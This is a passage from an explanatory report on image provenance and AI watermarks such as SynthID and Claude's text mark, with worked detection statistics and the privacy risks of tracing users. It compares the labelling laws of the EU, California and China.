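A reference image also preserves whatever the photographer later edits out. If the marcher blurs a friend's face in her ordinary photo, the face is still clear in the reference image. She can publish the blurred photo without proof, or publish the proof and expose her friend. A photographer who faces no danger herself may not think about the risk to other people in the photo, who never opted in.

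C2PA protects bystanders better here, at least when the software is well designed. An editor can record that someone blurred part of the picture without including the original, although a thumbnail may still show the face. With Apple's system, the safest course is to show the reference image only to a trusted newspaper, which can compare the two pictures and publish the blurred one, but the public would then have to trust the newspaper. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that the pictures match everywhere except the blurred area, but Apple's feature does not offer one.

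### Where the feature is missing

Apple did not launch Reference Image in China, citing "regulatory requirements" without naming them. In the EU it left out only the capture mode, so people there can develop and view reference images but cannot take photos for them with an iPhone 18 Pro. MacTechNews' *Echtheitsbeweis bei Fotos* noted that Apple gave no reason for this. On 13 October, Fabry (2026) reported in *Apple Reference Image* that capture was still unavailable.

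## SynthID and other watermarks on AI output

Apple certifies what a sensor recorded and also marks what its own AI changes. Apple (2026) announced in June that every photo adjusted with Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, would carry Google's hidden SynthID watermark. Pictures generated in Apple's Image Playground app carry it too, according to PetaPixel's *Apple’s All-New Image Playground Promises More Than Cartoons* (2026). OpenAI has also adopted SynthID for images made through ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its programming interface. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* describes this as SynthID's first use in the products of a major Google rival.

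The marcher could therefore take a genuine photo of the police line, shift its composition with Apple's new reframing tool, and publish a picture with an AI watermark in it.

### How an image watermark works

A picture of one million pixels has room for a signal that nobody can see. Suppose a program raises the brightness of some pixels by one step out of 255 and lowers the others by one step, following a secret pattern of plus and minus signs. To check a picture, a detector takes each pixel's difference from the average brightness, multiplies it by the sign in the pattern, and adds up the results. In a marked picture, the small changes all push the total the same way and contribute 1,000,000. The picture's own light and dark areas have nothing to do with the pattern, so they mostly cancel out. If they typically vary by 50 steps, they leave a remainder of around

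50 × √1,000,000 = 50,000

The hidden signal is 20 times as large, although no single pixel has visibly changed.

Cropping and resizing easily disrupt a fixed pattern like this because they move the pixels out of line with it. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel et al., 2025) describes a system that uses neural networks instead. After the image generator finishes a picture, a network called the encoder makes slight changes to the pixels, which a matching network, the decoder, can later detect. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use it with any image generator.

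By October 2025, Google had used SynthID on more than ten billion images and video frames. Gowal and colleagues also tested SynthID-O, a variant for partner companies, against other published methods. With every detector set to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures, SynthID-O missed the fewest marked pictures after a range of common changes. Human raters noticed the least damage to its pictures.

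That error rate comes from a comparison, and Google may use a stricter one in its products. But even small rates matter, because Gowal and colleagues expect decoders to check most of the content that people share on the web. If a social network ran a detector at 0.1% over a million unmarked photos, it would wrongly flag

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000

The photographers who took those 1,000 pictures would have to defend themselves against a false claim that they used AI, because of a check none of them requested.

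### A worked test for text

A text watermark works through the choice of words. A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time, and several candidates would often work equally well. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number settles the choice.

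A simple watermarking scheme uses a secret key and the last few words to divide the vocabulary in half before each new word. The model then slightly favours words from one half, which researchers call "green". The division changes at every step, so no word is always green and readers see nothing odd. Anyone with the key can reconstruct each division and count the green words.

A person writing without the key will pick a green word about half the time. In 200 words, that makes 100 green words on average, with a standard deviation of

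√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.07

Suppose a checker counts 130. The z-score gives the number of standard deviations between that count and the average:

z = (130 − 100) ÷ 7.07 ≈ 4.2

About one text in 75,000 would contain 130 or more green words by chance. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* compares the test to flipping a coin hundreds of times, where one head means nothing but all heads means somebody has probably loaded the coin.

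Short texts give much weaker evidence. If 26 words in a 40-word message are green, the share is the same 65%, but the z-score is only 1.9, and about one human message in 25 would score at least as high. Factual writing also leaves fewer word choices. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only right word is "Mathematica", so a watermark has no choice to influence.

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. The machine-learning researcher Raschka explains that the key and the recent words give every candidate word a score that looks random, and the model tends to choose candidates with favourable scores. The watermark uses these scores instead of a fixed green half. The checker then tests whether the words in a text score better than expected by chance. When Google DeepMind gave some Gemini users watermarked answers,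 their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference from those for unwatermarked answers.

### From a provider's mark to a user's number

Anthropic's text watermark shows only that Claude was probably involved, so it does not distinguish one Claude user from another. The company states that neither the mark nor its key would let anyone recover information about a user, an organisation or a chat. It says the same about the Content Credentials that Claude attaches to files.

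A payload can shrink the set quickly, because each extra bit doubles the number of different messages. With 33 bits, a provider could number

2³³ = 8,589,934,592

users, or about 8.6 billion, which is more than the population of the world. Image watermarks have room for this. PixelSeal, which did well in the benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues, carries 256 bits.

In their survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) list a user ID among the things a watermark's message can hold, along with a model ID or a timestamp. They also say that one problem watermarking should solve is tracing the people responsible for misuse. Even if error correction doubled the length of a 33-bit number, it would fill only about a quarter of PixelSeal's message.

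SynthID-Image carries a payload, and Gowal and colleagues write that adapting it lets Google serve "different generative models, users and deployment scenarios". A "user" here could be a partner company with its own code, so the phrase does not show that Google assigns numbers to individual people. Apple and OpenAI say their marks signal that AI made or edited a picture. But nobody outside the company can read a payload without the decoder, so people who use these products have to trust the company's account of what it contains.

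Tracing users through text is also easier than it might seem. Suppose a provider gives each of its ten million users a different key, and later tests a 200-word passage with every one. If it accepts any key with at least 130 green words, it will also match

10,000,000 ÷ 75,000 ≈ 133

innocent users. Now suppose the passage has 400 words, of which 260 are green. The z-score rises to 6, and the chance of a false match falls to about one in a billion for each key. Across ten million keys, only about one search in a hundred would match an innocent user.

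So a passage only twice as long could let the provider identify the customer who requested the text, as well as the model that wrote it. Identification is harder with real text, because facts limit the choice of words and people edit the output, but an ordinary newspaper column could still be long enough. Anthropic's mark is anonymous because the company decided not to use user-specific keys, and a government could press a provider to use them.

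User numbers would also make forgery more harmful. Cao and colleagues warn that an attacker may copy a valid watermark from a legitimate picture onto a harmful one. If the copied watermark contains a user's number, the forgery frames that user, whereas a mark that shows only the provider would embarrass the company.

### What the provider's logs can add

A provider that logs what its users generate doesn't need a number in the watermark to trace output to them. In *AI watermarking is not the real trap*, the commentator andreisavine argues that these logs create a chain of custody before any watermark does. The commentator predicts that employers and litigants will use the logs before intelligence agencies do, since an employer may control its staff's accounts and a litigant can demand records in court.

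That argument is persuasive about where the identifying information sits, but a watermark makes that information easier to find. If a dissident uses AI to draw a cartoon of the president and posts it anonymously, the police can use the watermark to identify which company to send the order to, instead of having to guess.

A signed record that includes the time can narrow the search further. If a provider made 50 million pictures a day and recorded the time to the second, its log would contain about

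50,000,000 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 580

requests for that second. A search of the prompts for the president's name might leave one. The company adds the mark, but the cartoonist bears the risk, and how long the provider keeps prompts may matter more to her than anything in the watermark.

### Handing over a file to have it checked

A signature check needs only a public key, so it can run on the viewer's own device, but watermark detectors usually depend on something secret. An attacker with unlimited access to a detector could learn to defeat or imitate the mark, so Gowal and colleagues suggest limiting the number of queries. Providers therefore tend to run detectors on their own servers, and people who want to check content have to send it to the provider.

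OpenAI has a web page where people can upload an image to have it checked. Google added a check to its Gemini app in November 2025 (Kohli and Richardson, 2025, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*). Anyone who uses either check gives the company the image, as with the upload sites for Content Credentials.

Checking text makes the exposure worse because the test needs a long sample. An editor who wonders whether Claude wrote a leaked memo has to send Anthropic a substantial passage, since ten harmless words would be too few. That passage could be enough to identify the memo and perhaps the few people who had copies. The risk would be small if Anthropic deleted the passage immediately, but she could not confirm the deletion herself.

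Most people cannot check text for Claude's mark. Anthropic limits its text detector to a private preview for organisations such as regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and educational bodies, and for some businesses that need to check their own Claude output, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2022 proposal started this family of methods, welcomed the European rule behind the marks. But he was "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detection tools, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle*.

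Restricting access to the detector makes accusations harder to answer. A university with access could test a student's essay, but the student could not check it for a mark beforehand or repeat the test afterwards. Opening the detector to everyone would fix this, but it would also let hostile readers test anyone's writing and give attackers more chances to study the mark.

### Writers who use AI for translation or because of a disability

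In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the EU's AI Act. The marks apply worldwide and in every Claude product, and by December the company had extended them to many older models. Many customers cancelled their subscriptions, according to Monash Lens, and some feared that a mark in their writing would lead others to assume AI had done all the work.

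Masnick (2026) makes a similar objection in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*. There are many ways to use AI in writing, but a watermark shows only whether someone used it "at all". Masnick expects people who dislike AI to use detectors against those who use it reasonably. A follow-up on Techdirt specifically names non-native English speakers and some disabled people.

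CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes an analyst who spends a week on research and argument, then asks AI to make the English sound natural. The model may choose every word of the final version, and a watermark cannot show who did the thinking. A disabled writer may also lose privacy. If typing is painful, she might dictate rough notes and let a model turn them into sentences. If her employer finds the watermark and accuses her of cheating, she may have to disclose her disability to defend herself, even though the watermark contains no personal data.

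Anthropic's reply is that the mark attaches only to words Claude chooses. How much this helps depends on the kind of assistance. Suppose a report has 1,000 words, and that 65% of the model's words are green, compared with 50% of the writer's own:

| Help from the model | Words it chose | Expected green words | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar | 30 | 504.5 | 0.3 |
| Rewriting awkward passages | 400 | 560 | 3.8 |
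| Translation | 1,000 | 650 | 9.5 |

The proofread report looks like any other human text, but the translated one would stand out more clearly than the 200-word example, even if the writer supplied every idea. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press offices could put an AI signature on releases they had only cleaned up, translated or formatted. Based on these figures, the warning is right about translation but probably exaggerated for light cleanup.

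Anthropic also says openly that a detected mark doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it, but this disclosure won't protect the analyst if her employer ignores it. *Watermarks are not the solution* (Earp et al., 2026) argues that even perfect detection may be a poor guide to a person's intellectual contribution. A journal would have to ask about the research itself to learn who did it.

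Anthropic could mark less text. According to Techdirt, the EU's code of practice does not require marks on text that a model merely translated, spellchecked or cleaned up. The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026) notes the odd result that a publisher may print a wholly AI-written article without a label if a named person takes responsibility for it. Masnick accepts that separating the exempt kinds of text would be complicated. An exemption would also encourage people to disguise other requests as translations. Masnick is more skeptical of Anthropic's claim that it has no "durable" way to limit the marks to Europe, since websites commonly restrict features by country.

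The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* reports that OpenAI had a text watermark and a detector ready for about a year but was divided over releasing them. Its concerns included stigma for non-native English speakers and the fact that some customers said they would use ChatGPT less.

Masnick's objection seems right about translation and extensive rewriting. Restricting access to the detector limits the harm from strangers, but some of the institutions whose judgement matters most to a writer, such as universities and publishers, can still use it.

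### What survives ordinary use, and what nobody marked

A text watermark survives copying and pasting because the mark is in the words. Anthropic expects it to survive light editing but not necessarily heavy editing or mixing with other writing. Some older Claude models may also fail to mark text reliably when a developer changes the settings for how the model samples words. The Scholarly Kitchen (2026) notes that nobody can know in advance how much rewriting would erase a mark. A translator who revises Claude's draft by hand therefore cannot tell whether the finished text still carries one.

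Image watermarks do not cover every AI edit. Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) explains that some changes are too small to mark, such as recolouring a small flower in the background. But an edit's size is a poor guide to its importance, since changing one digit of a police officer's shoulder number could alter fewer pixels than recolouring the flower.

Open-weight models leave a larger gap because anyone can download one and run it on their own computer, without a provider handling the output. SynthID-Image is a separate program that a provider applies after generation, so a downloaded model's pictures carry its watermark only if the person running the model adds it. The Next Web likewise notes that OpenAI's marks do nothing about images from less scrupulous sources.

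The person who faked the picture of a police beating could therefore publish it without a watermark, while the marcher's reframed photo of a real police line carries an AI watermark. A website that treated the watermark as a sign of deception would flag the marcher's photo and miss the fake.

### A valid human record beside an AI watermark

A file can also carry two signals that appear to contradict each other. Suppose a social network removes the manifest from the AI picture of the beating, and an illustrator then opens the picture in a drawing program, which finds no earlier record. If the illustrator adds a caption and exports the result as original work, the program may sign a manifest with the source type for pictures that a human made without generative tools. The signature is valid and the hash matches, but the pixels still contain Google's or OpenAI's watermark.

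Both checks worked correctly, because the program did sign this file and the pixels did pass through an AI system. Software can read the signature or the watermark without checking for the other, so two websites could give the same picture opposite labels.

| | AI watermark detected | No AI watermark detected |
|---|---|---|
| Valid record of camera or human origin | A real photo with an AI edit, or an AI picture with a misleading record | A real photo or human work, or an unmarked AI picture with a misleading record |
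| Valid record of AI origin | An AI picture, or a real photo that somebody edited with AI | The same, from a provider that adds no watermark or with a mark that has worn away |
| No record | Someone used this provider's AI at some point | Almost anything |

The upper left cell is the most troubling for photographers. It contains both the marcher's reframed photo and the illustrator's copy of the invented beating, so a rule that always gives one signal priority over the other would misjudge one of them.

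In a February 2026 study, Young and colleagues at Microsoft compared 60 combinations of signed records, watermarks and fingerprints to find ones that avoid such confusion. They considered how each would hold up if metadata was lost or someone manipulated the file. They have high confidence only in a manifest that passes the check, or a watermark that leads back to such a manifest. They consider fingerprints useful for forensic work but too prone to mistaken matches for high-confidence public labels.

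Linking the signals this way would help with the illustrator's picture, because the watermark would lead to the generator's original manifest and a viewer could see that it contradicted the newer one. For the reframed photo, the recovered record could correctly show a camera capture followed by an AI edit.

The link has a privacy cost, because a watermark that leads to one particular manifest cannot be the same in every picture. Google's 100 billion marked images and videos would need 37-bit numbers, since

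2³⁷ ≈ 137 billion

while 36 bits would provide only about 69 billion. Such a number identifies a file, and it identifies a person only if the stored record or the provider's logs connect the two. Under such a scheme, the cartoonist, who had been one of all the provider's users, would have a mark in her drawing that pointed to a single entry in a database.

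## European and Californian law on AI output and cameras

European law does not require the cartoonist's drawing to carry a unique number, but Californian law comes close to requiring one. Both laws began to apply to AI companies on 2 August 2026, and neither requires anyone to put a person's name in a file. They differ most over real recordings, because the European rule covers only what AI systems generate or alter, while California will extend its law to large websites in 2027 and to new cameras and phones in 2028.

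### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the current text. Providers must mark the audio, images, video and text their systems generate so that software can detect the marks. Deployers must tell the audience when they publish a deepfake, meaning AI-made or AI-altered media that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. They must also label AI text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest.

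Providers do not have to mark output when the system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter what the user supplied. Deployers do not have to label human-reviewed text if a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. Deployers can disclose a deepfake in obvious satire or fiction in a way that does not spoil the work. Uses authorised by law for investigating crime are also exempt.

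The satire exception does not apply to the hidden mark. A cartoonist who uses AI to draw the president may not have to label the drawing, since nobody would mistake it for a real scene, but the company whose system drew it still has to mark the file.

In July the European Commission adopted guidelines on these exceptions. Santos and Castellanos (2026), in *EU AI Act Transparency Rules Are Now In Effect*, report that the guidelines exempt minor alterations such as cropping, reframing and AI translation. If the exemption covers the tool the marcher used, Apple chose to put an AI watermark on her photo of the police line. Anthropic also marks translations that the law may not require it to mark.

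The guidelines also exempt purely personal use from the duty to label. Santos and Castellanos think this exemption matters most, because private individuals make many of the deepfakes that spread widely and do harm. The person who invented the police beating might therefore break no labelling rule. Closing this gap would reduce privacy, because a government can enforce a rule against anonymous individuals only by finding out who they are.

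Shortly before the rules took effect, the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the marking deadline to 2 December 2026 for generative systems already on the market but kept 2 August for new ones. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The same regulation makes the Commission's AI Office the enforcer for most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The office can inspect premises and order a company to keep any data it considers necessary for checking compliance. Such an order would matter to the cartoonist if it covered records of what users generated. The office may use what it collects only to enforce the AI Act, but the company would still hold the records if the police came with a court order.

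### What the Code of Practice says about personal data

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) explains how to mark content, which Article 50 does not specify. Signing is voluntary, according to the European Commission's page on the code, and the AI Office will review the code at least every two years. Signing does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with Article 50.

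A signatory normally has to mark each file with both an invisible watermark and signed metadata recording that AI generated or altered the file. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens (words or parts of words) needs no mark.

The compulsory metadata contains no name, account or prompt. It must include a timestamp if the system knows the time, which could help somebody search the provider's logs. The code doesn't specify how precise the timestamp must be, so a provider could reduce this risk by rounding it.

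Bontcheva and colleagues encourage companies to add more information, including the names of the system and its provider and the kinds of edits made, but "without including privacy-sensitive or business-sensitive information". If personal information is strictly necessary, or a user asks to include it, the company must follow EU data protection law and should preferably store the information separately from the AI mark. IPTC interprets this encouragement as referring to C2PA and CAWG metadata. CAWG's specifications are the ones that attach names, so a company that followed this advice could end up with software that offers to identify its users. If the software filled in a user's name without telling her, the company could hardly claim that she had asked to include it.

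The code also allows companies to keep logs for recognising their own output. These logs must contain only the output, respect the protection of journalists' sources, and give users control over what the company keeps and for how long. Because the logs contain no prompts, the police could not search them for prompts that mention the president. However, the ban on storing prompts applies only to logs kept for detection, and a company may keep prompts for other reasons, such as investigating abuse.

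People who check files get firmer protection. Signatories must offer free detectors, delete submitted content immediately after the check, and use it only for detection, apart from narrow exceptions such as preventing abuse. The code encourages them to accept a derivative of the file that does not reveal its content. Detection must also work when faces are blurred before upload, so the marcher could have a picture checked without showing a company her friend's face.

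A later deadline could expose more files. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together, though they may choose how. One option is a "signpost", a publicly readable mark that indicates which company's detector to use. Another is a common system that routes queries to the relevant detectors. If 30 companies took part and an editor wanted to check a leaked photo, a routing service that could not tell where to send it might try all 30. Software that looked for a signpost and found none could stop without sending the photo anywhere. Under the code, companies that use routing are to avoid unnecessary traffic when they can read a signpost. However, a signpost also lets anyone, including the police, see which provider to approach about a drawing.

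### WITNESS on the drafts and the final code

WITNESS took part in the drafting and responded to every version. In *Privacy-First Transparency* (2026), it objected that the first draft did not mention privacy, and warned that persistent identifiers could let someone profile people across contexts. It wanted marks to exclude personally identifiable information by default. WITNESS pointed out that the second draft addressed privacy for watermarks and logs but not for signed metadata. The final version extended the advice against privacy-sensitive information to signed metadata, but only as a condition on the optional details.

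WITNESS also asked for an explicit right to remove personal information from a provenance record, at the person's request or when the record did not need that information. The final code contains no such right. It requires signatories to prohibit people from intentionally removing or tampering with metadata marks, with exceptions for legitimate processing such as security audits and research. A dissident who removes a mark for her own safety would have to argue that this also counts as legitimate processing.

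WITNESS (2026), however, mainly criticises the final code for requiring too little information in the compulsory mark. It argues that a bare "made by AI" flag does not help people understand what they are looking at, and that a record of a file's origin and changes should be compulsory, with privacy protections. It adds that "the right to remain unverified matters as much as the ability to verify."

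These demands are compatible if lawmakers can separate information about tools from information about people, as WITNESS proposed for the second draft. Companies would have to record the tools, models and operations used, and their sequence, while data traceable to individuals would be protected by default. This would help the marcher, because viewers could see that her AI edit was small. But the Maryland researchers linked pictures from the same device using tool versions and the order of edits, which WITNESS would make compulsory to record. The bare flag is less useful to viewers but safer for anyone with recognisable editing habits.

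WITNESS also objects that the code only encourages developers of open-weight models to build in marking, which does little to close the gap these models leave.

### California's law, from AI companies to cameras

The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), a chapter of the California Business and Professions Code, began as bill SB 942. In October 2025, a second bill, AB 853, delayed its start from 1 January 2026 to 2 August 2026 and added the duties for websites and cameras.

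The Act covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. Their providers must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio the systems create, and must let users add a visible label. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* explains that text generators fall within the definition of a generative system, but that the duties do not extend to text.

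Where feasible and reasonable, the hidden disclosure must convey the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and "a unique identifier". The Act does not specify what this identifier refers to. If each file gets its own number, someone with the provider's logs might be able to trace the cartoonist's drawing to her account. The disclosure must also be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible.

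| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| AI output | From 2 August 2026, or 2 December for older systems | From 2 August 2026, for systems with over a million monthly visitors or users |
| Text | Covered | Not covered |
| Content of the hidden mark | That AI generated or altered the file | Provider, system and version, time and date, unique identifier |
| Large websites | The voluntary code encourages them to keep AI marks | From 1 January 2027, they must detect, show and keep provenance data |
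| Websites offering AI models for download | No marking duty under the code | From 1 January 2027, they may not knowingly offer systems that add no disclosures |
| Cameras | No duty | Devices first produced for sale in the state from 1 January 2028 |

The website rules cover social networks, file-sharing services, search engines and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users. These services must look for provenance data in standard formats, show users whether a file came from an AI system or a camera, and let them inspect the details. They must also, where feasible, avoid knowingly removing a digital signature or the data about the system that made the file. Social networks that now delete all metadata from uploads, which protects people who never thought about metadata, will have to stop deleting all of it from files in standard formats.

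The definition that covers cameras also includes phones and voice recorders. Makers must give users the option of including a hidden disclosure with the maker's name, the device's name and version, and the time and date. They must also embed disclosures by default. Both requirements apply only as far as they are technically feasible and compatible with widely adopted specifications. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), begins with the value of genuine recordings as "powerful evidence of the truth".

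In some ways the Act is less strict about cameras than about AI systems. It does not require a camera's disclosure to include a unique identifier, a location or the owner's name, or to be hard to remove. If the marcher buys a new phone in 2028, she can still turn the feature off or delete the record before posting a photo.

A camera user can choose to turn off provenance data only if she knows it is on. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required makers to tell people about the provenance settings when they first recorded something, show an indicator whenever an app applied the data, and let them opt out in the default camera app. Amendments in September 2025 removed several duties of camera makers and websites, according to the Legislature's later analysis, *California AI Transparency Act* (2025). The enacted law still provides for a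 choice, but it requires neither the notice nor the indicator.

Only the Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsels can sue for the Act's penalties, which are $5,000 per violation. Each day counts separately for AI providers, large websites and camera makers, so one violation lasting a year would cost

365 × $5,000 = $1,825,000

The maximum European fine for a company with €50 billion in turnover would be €1.5 billion. If a court struck down part of AB 853, such as the camera duty, the rest could still stand because the legislature made the bill's provisions severable.

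### System data, personal data and the signature between them

The California Business and Professions Code divides provenance data by whether it could be linked to a person. "System provenance data" describes the type of device or service, or the content's authenticity, and cannot reasonably be associated with a particular user. "Personal provenance data" contains personal information, or unique details of a device, system or service that could reasonably be associated with a particular user. The phone model in the marcher's manifest would normally be system data, and her name or the phone's serial number would be personal data.

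The test depends on what the data can reveal, which is better than a fixed list of harmless fields. But the Act does not specify who must be able to make the association. The provider may be able to link a file number to a customer account even though a newspaper reader cannot.

Under California's law, AI companies' detection tools must show any system data they find and must not show personal data. The company may not keep personal provenance data from a submitted file, or keep the file longer than necessary. It also may not collect or retain personal information about the tool's users, except contact details from those who send feedback and agree to a reply. The company should therefore hold little data about an editor who uses the tool to check a leaked video. On paper, these rules are stricter than the European code, which permits limited traffic logs for security.

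AB 853 added an exception that weakens the split between personal and system provenance data. Personal provenance data now "does not include information contained within a digital signature", and the Act defines a digital signature as a method that identifies the user or entity vouching for the signed information. When a freelance photographer signs with a certificate in her own name, her name is not system data, because it can be associated with a particular user. If the certificate counts as part of the signature, her name is not personal data either, and the ban on revealing personal data no longer covers it.

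The exception probably exists because viewers cannot check a signature without seeing the certificate. It does not seem to cover everything the signature protects. The Act distinguishes the signature from the "signed section", so a GPS position in a signed manifest could still count as personal data. The identity assertion is harder to classify because it is part of the signed manifest but also contains its own signature.

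The exception matters more from 2027, when large websites may not knowingly strip signatures. They may still remove personal data outside the signature, but the Act doesn't require them to, though other privacy laws might. The ban on showing personal data applies only to AI companies' detection tools. A website could redact the GPS position from each manifest and sign a new claim, or it could leave the manifest unchanged, which takes less work. If it left the manifest unchanged, the design of the camera's certificate would determine much of what the public can see, so one-use certificates like the Pixel's would matter more.

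### Could a marking rule become an identity rule?

Critics of watermark mandates, including Techdirt, fear that rules for labelling AI content will end up identifying people who record real events. That outcome would take several steps, not all of which depend on legislators.

| Step | What would bring it about |
|---|---|
| AI companies mark their output | Already law in the EU and California |
| Large websites keep and show provenance records | Californian law from 2027; a company's choice elsewhere |
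| New cameras add records unless the owner declines | Californian law from 2028; a company's choice elsewhere |
| Software adds the user's account name | A product default |
| Websites favour signed files, or accept only named ones | A website's own rules |
| Everyone must put a verified name in the record | New law |

Neither law requires people to give their names to create or publish anything, so such a requirement would be a large change. The drafting history does not show steady movement toward one. The European code gained privacy protections between its first draft and its final version. California's legislators removed protections for camera users, but they did not add the owner's identity to what a camera must disclose.

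A photographer can lose her anonymity without any official ordering that she be identified, if a camera app attaches her account name by default and a website keeps the record and shows it to everyone. In WITNESS's scenarios, the filmmaker whose software adds her name could be exposed under present law, while the reporter who must register before publishing could be exposed only if a government passed a further law.

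California's camera duty makes it more likely that default settings will lead websites to require signed photos. The duty will put provenance software on devices whose owners never asked for it, and makers may find it simpler to sell the same phone everywhere than to build a separate version for California. Once most new phones sign their photos, a website that demands signatures will lose fewer users. European law does not push camera makers toward signing, but European buyers could still end up with the Californian default.

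The argument is therefore weak evidence that these laws will turn into compulsory identification, though it is stronger as a warning about what companies may build around them. California could remove much of the danger and keep signed photos by restoring the first-use notice and forbidding large websites to display personal data unless the owner has chosen to publish it. It would also need to narrow the signature exception, because otherwise the ban would not cover the name in a certificate.

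## Chinese and Indian labelling rules and identifiable users

China requires AI companies to give each file a number and to check who their users are, though it does not require them to put a user's name in the file either. Together, the number and the identity check can make a mark on AI output much more revealing than the European one.

China's labelling duty comes from the *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which took effect on 1 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued the Measures with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator. It published an explanation alongside the official Chinese text, *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知* (2025). One stated aim of the Measures is to establish who generated a piece of content, as well as whether AI was involved.

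### Visible labels, hidden labels and suspected AI

In China, providers must put a visible label on AI output that might mislead the public. A mandatory standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025), sets the details. On a video, the height of the lettering must be at least 5% of the picture's shortest side, or 54 pixels at 1,920 × 1,080, and the label must stay on screen for at least two seconds. An audio clip can carry a spoken notice or a short-long-short-short rhythm, which is Morse code for "AI".

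The hidden label goes into the file's metadata. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, an English translation of the standard, gives its fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Label | 1 if AI made the content, 2 if it may have, 3 if somebody suspects it did |
| ContentProducer | Name or code of the AI provider |
| ProduceID | The provider's unique number for this content |
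| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the platform that distributes it |
| PropagateID | The platform's unique number for this content |
| Two reserved fields | Optional security data, such as a digital signature |

The label has no field for the user. The Measures encourage watermarks but do not require them, because the regulator thought they might be technically difficult or costly.

Social networks must check the metadata of what people upload. If they find a hidden label, they must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If they find no label but the uploader declares the use of AI, they must say that the content may be AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but they detect traces of AI, they must say that they suspect the content is AI-generated. In all three cases, they also write their own name and a content number into the file.

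The duty to flag suspected AI content can affect people who have never used AI. The law covers only synthetic content, but if a detector mistook the marcher's genuine photo of the police line for AI output, the platform would have to publicly flag it as suspected AI and add a number that could lead back to her upload.

### Asking for a video without the visible label

Under Article 9 of the Measures, a user can ask for output without the visible label. The provider may agree if its user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling, but it must then keep logs, including information about the recipient, for at least six months. The recipient information matters most for privacy. It appears in the Cyberspace Administration of China's Chinese text and in the law firm HSF Kramer's summary, *China Releases Laws to Mandate Labelling of AIGC*, but the English version in AGORA's *Measures for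 Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) mentions only "relevant logs".

The hidden label stays in the file, and the user must still declare the AI content and label it visibly before publishing it. Someone who asks for a copy without the visible label therefore gives the provider a reason to record who she is. The provider must keep the log for at least six months, and Article 9 sets no deadline for deleting it.

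### Real names behind the numbers

An older set of rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), has applied since January 2023 to "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for techniques that generate or alter media. Providers must verify each user's real identity, for example through a mobile phone number, an identity document number or the national online identity service, and may not let unverified users publish anything through their services.

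Providers must also review what users type in and what the system produces, keep logs, and report illegal content to the authorities. When regulators or the police inspect a service, the provider must give them the technical help and data they need. Under the 2025 Measures, providers should also share label information more widely to help fight crime.

A content number, like California's unique identifier, can be traced to a person only through the provider's records. Chinese providers have to check who their users are, whereas a Californian provider might know a customer only by a throwaway email address. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) put the number of people using generative AI in China at 602 million. The provider's name in the label narrows the possible creators from that group to one company's customers, and the content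 number could narrow them to one person.

### One satirical video, step by step

Suppose the cartoonist lives in China. She uses a domestic AI service to make a video of a minister sleeping through a meeting about floods, then posts it under a pseudonym.

| Step | Required by the rules, or inferred? |
|---|---|
| The AI service verifies her identity | Required |
| The service reviews her prompt and the finished video | Required |
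| It writes its name and a unique number into the file | Required |
| Its log connects that number to her account | Inferred: the rules require logs but do not spell out this connection |
| The social network finds the label, shows a notice and adds its own number | Required |
| The police read the AI service's name and number from a copy | Inferred: this works if the metadata is still there |
| The service gives the police her account details | Inferred: it must assist with inspections, but the rules do not describe a request about one satirist |
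| Her phone number leads to her name | Inferred: this depends on the identity check and the phone company's records |

The inference about the log is strong, since a unique number would be of little use without a record to look up. The label is less certain to survive. Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) reports an open trade in removing AI labels, with basic tools costing 9.9 yuan (about $1.40). More elaborate services clean the metadata, convert the file several times and repost it across platforms.

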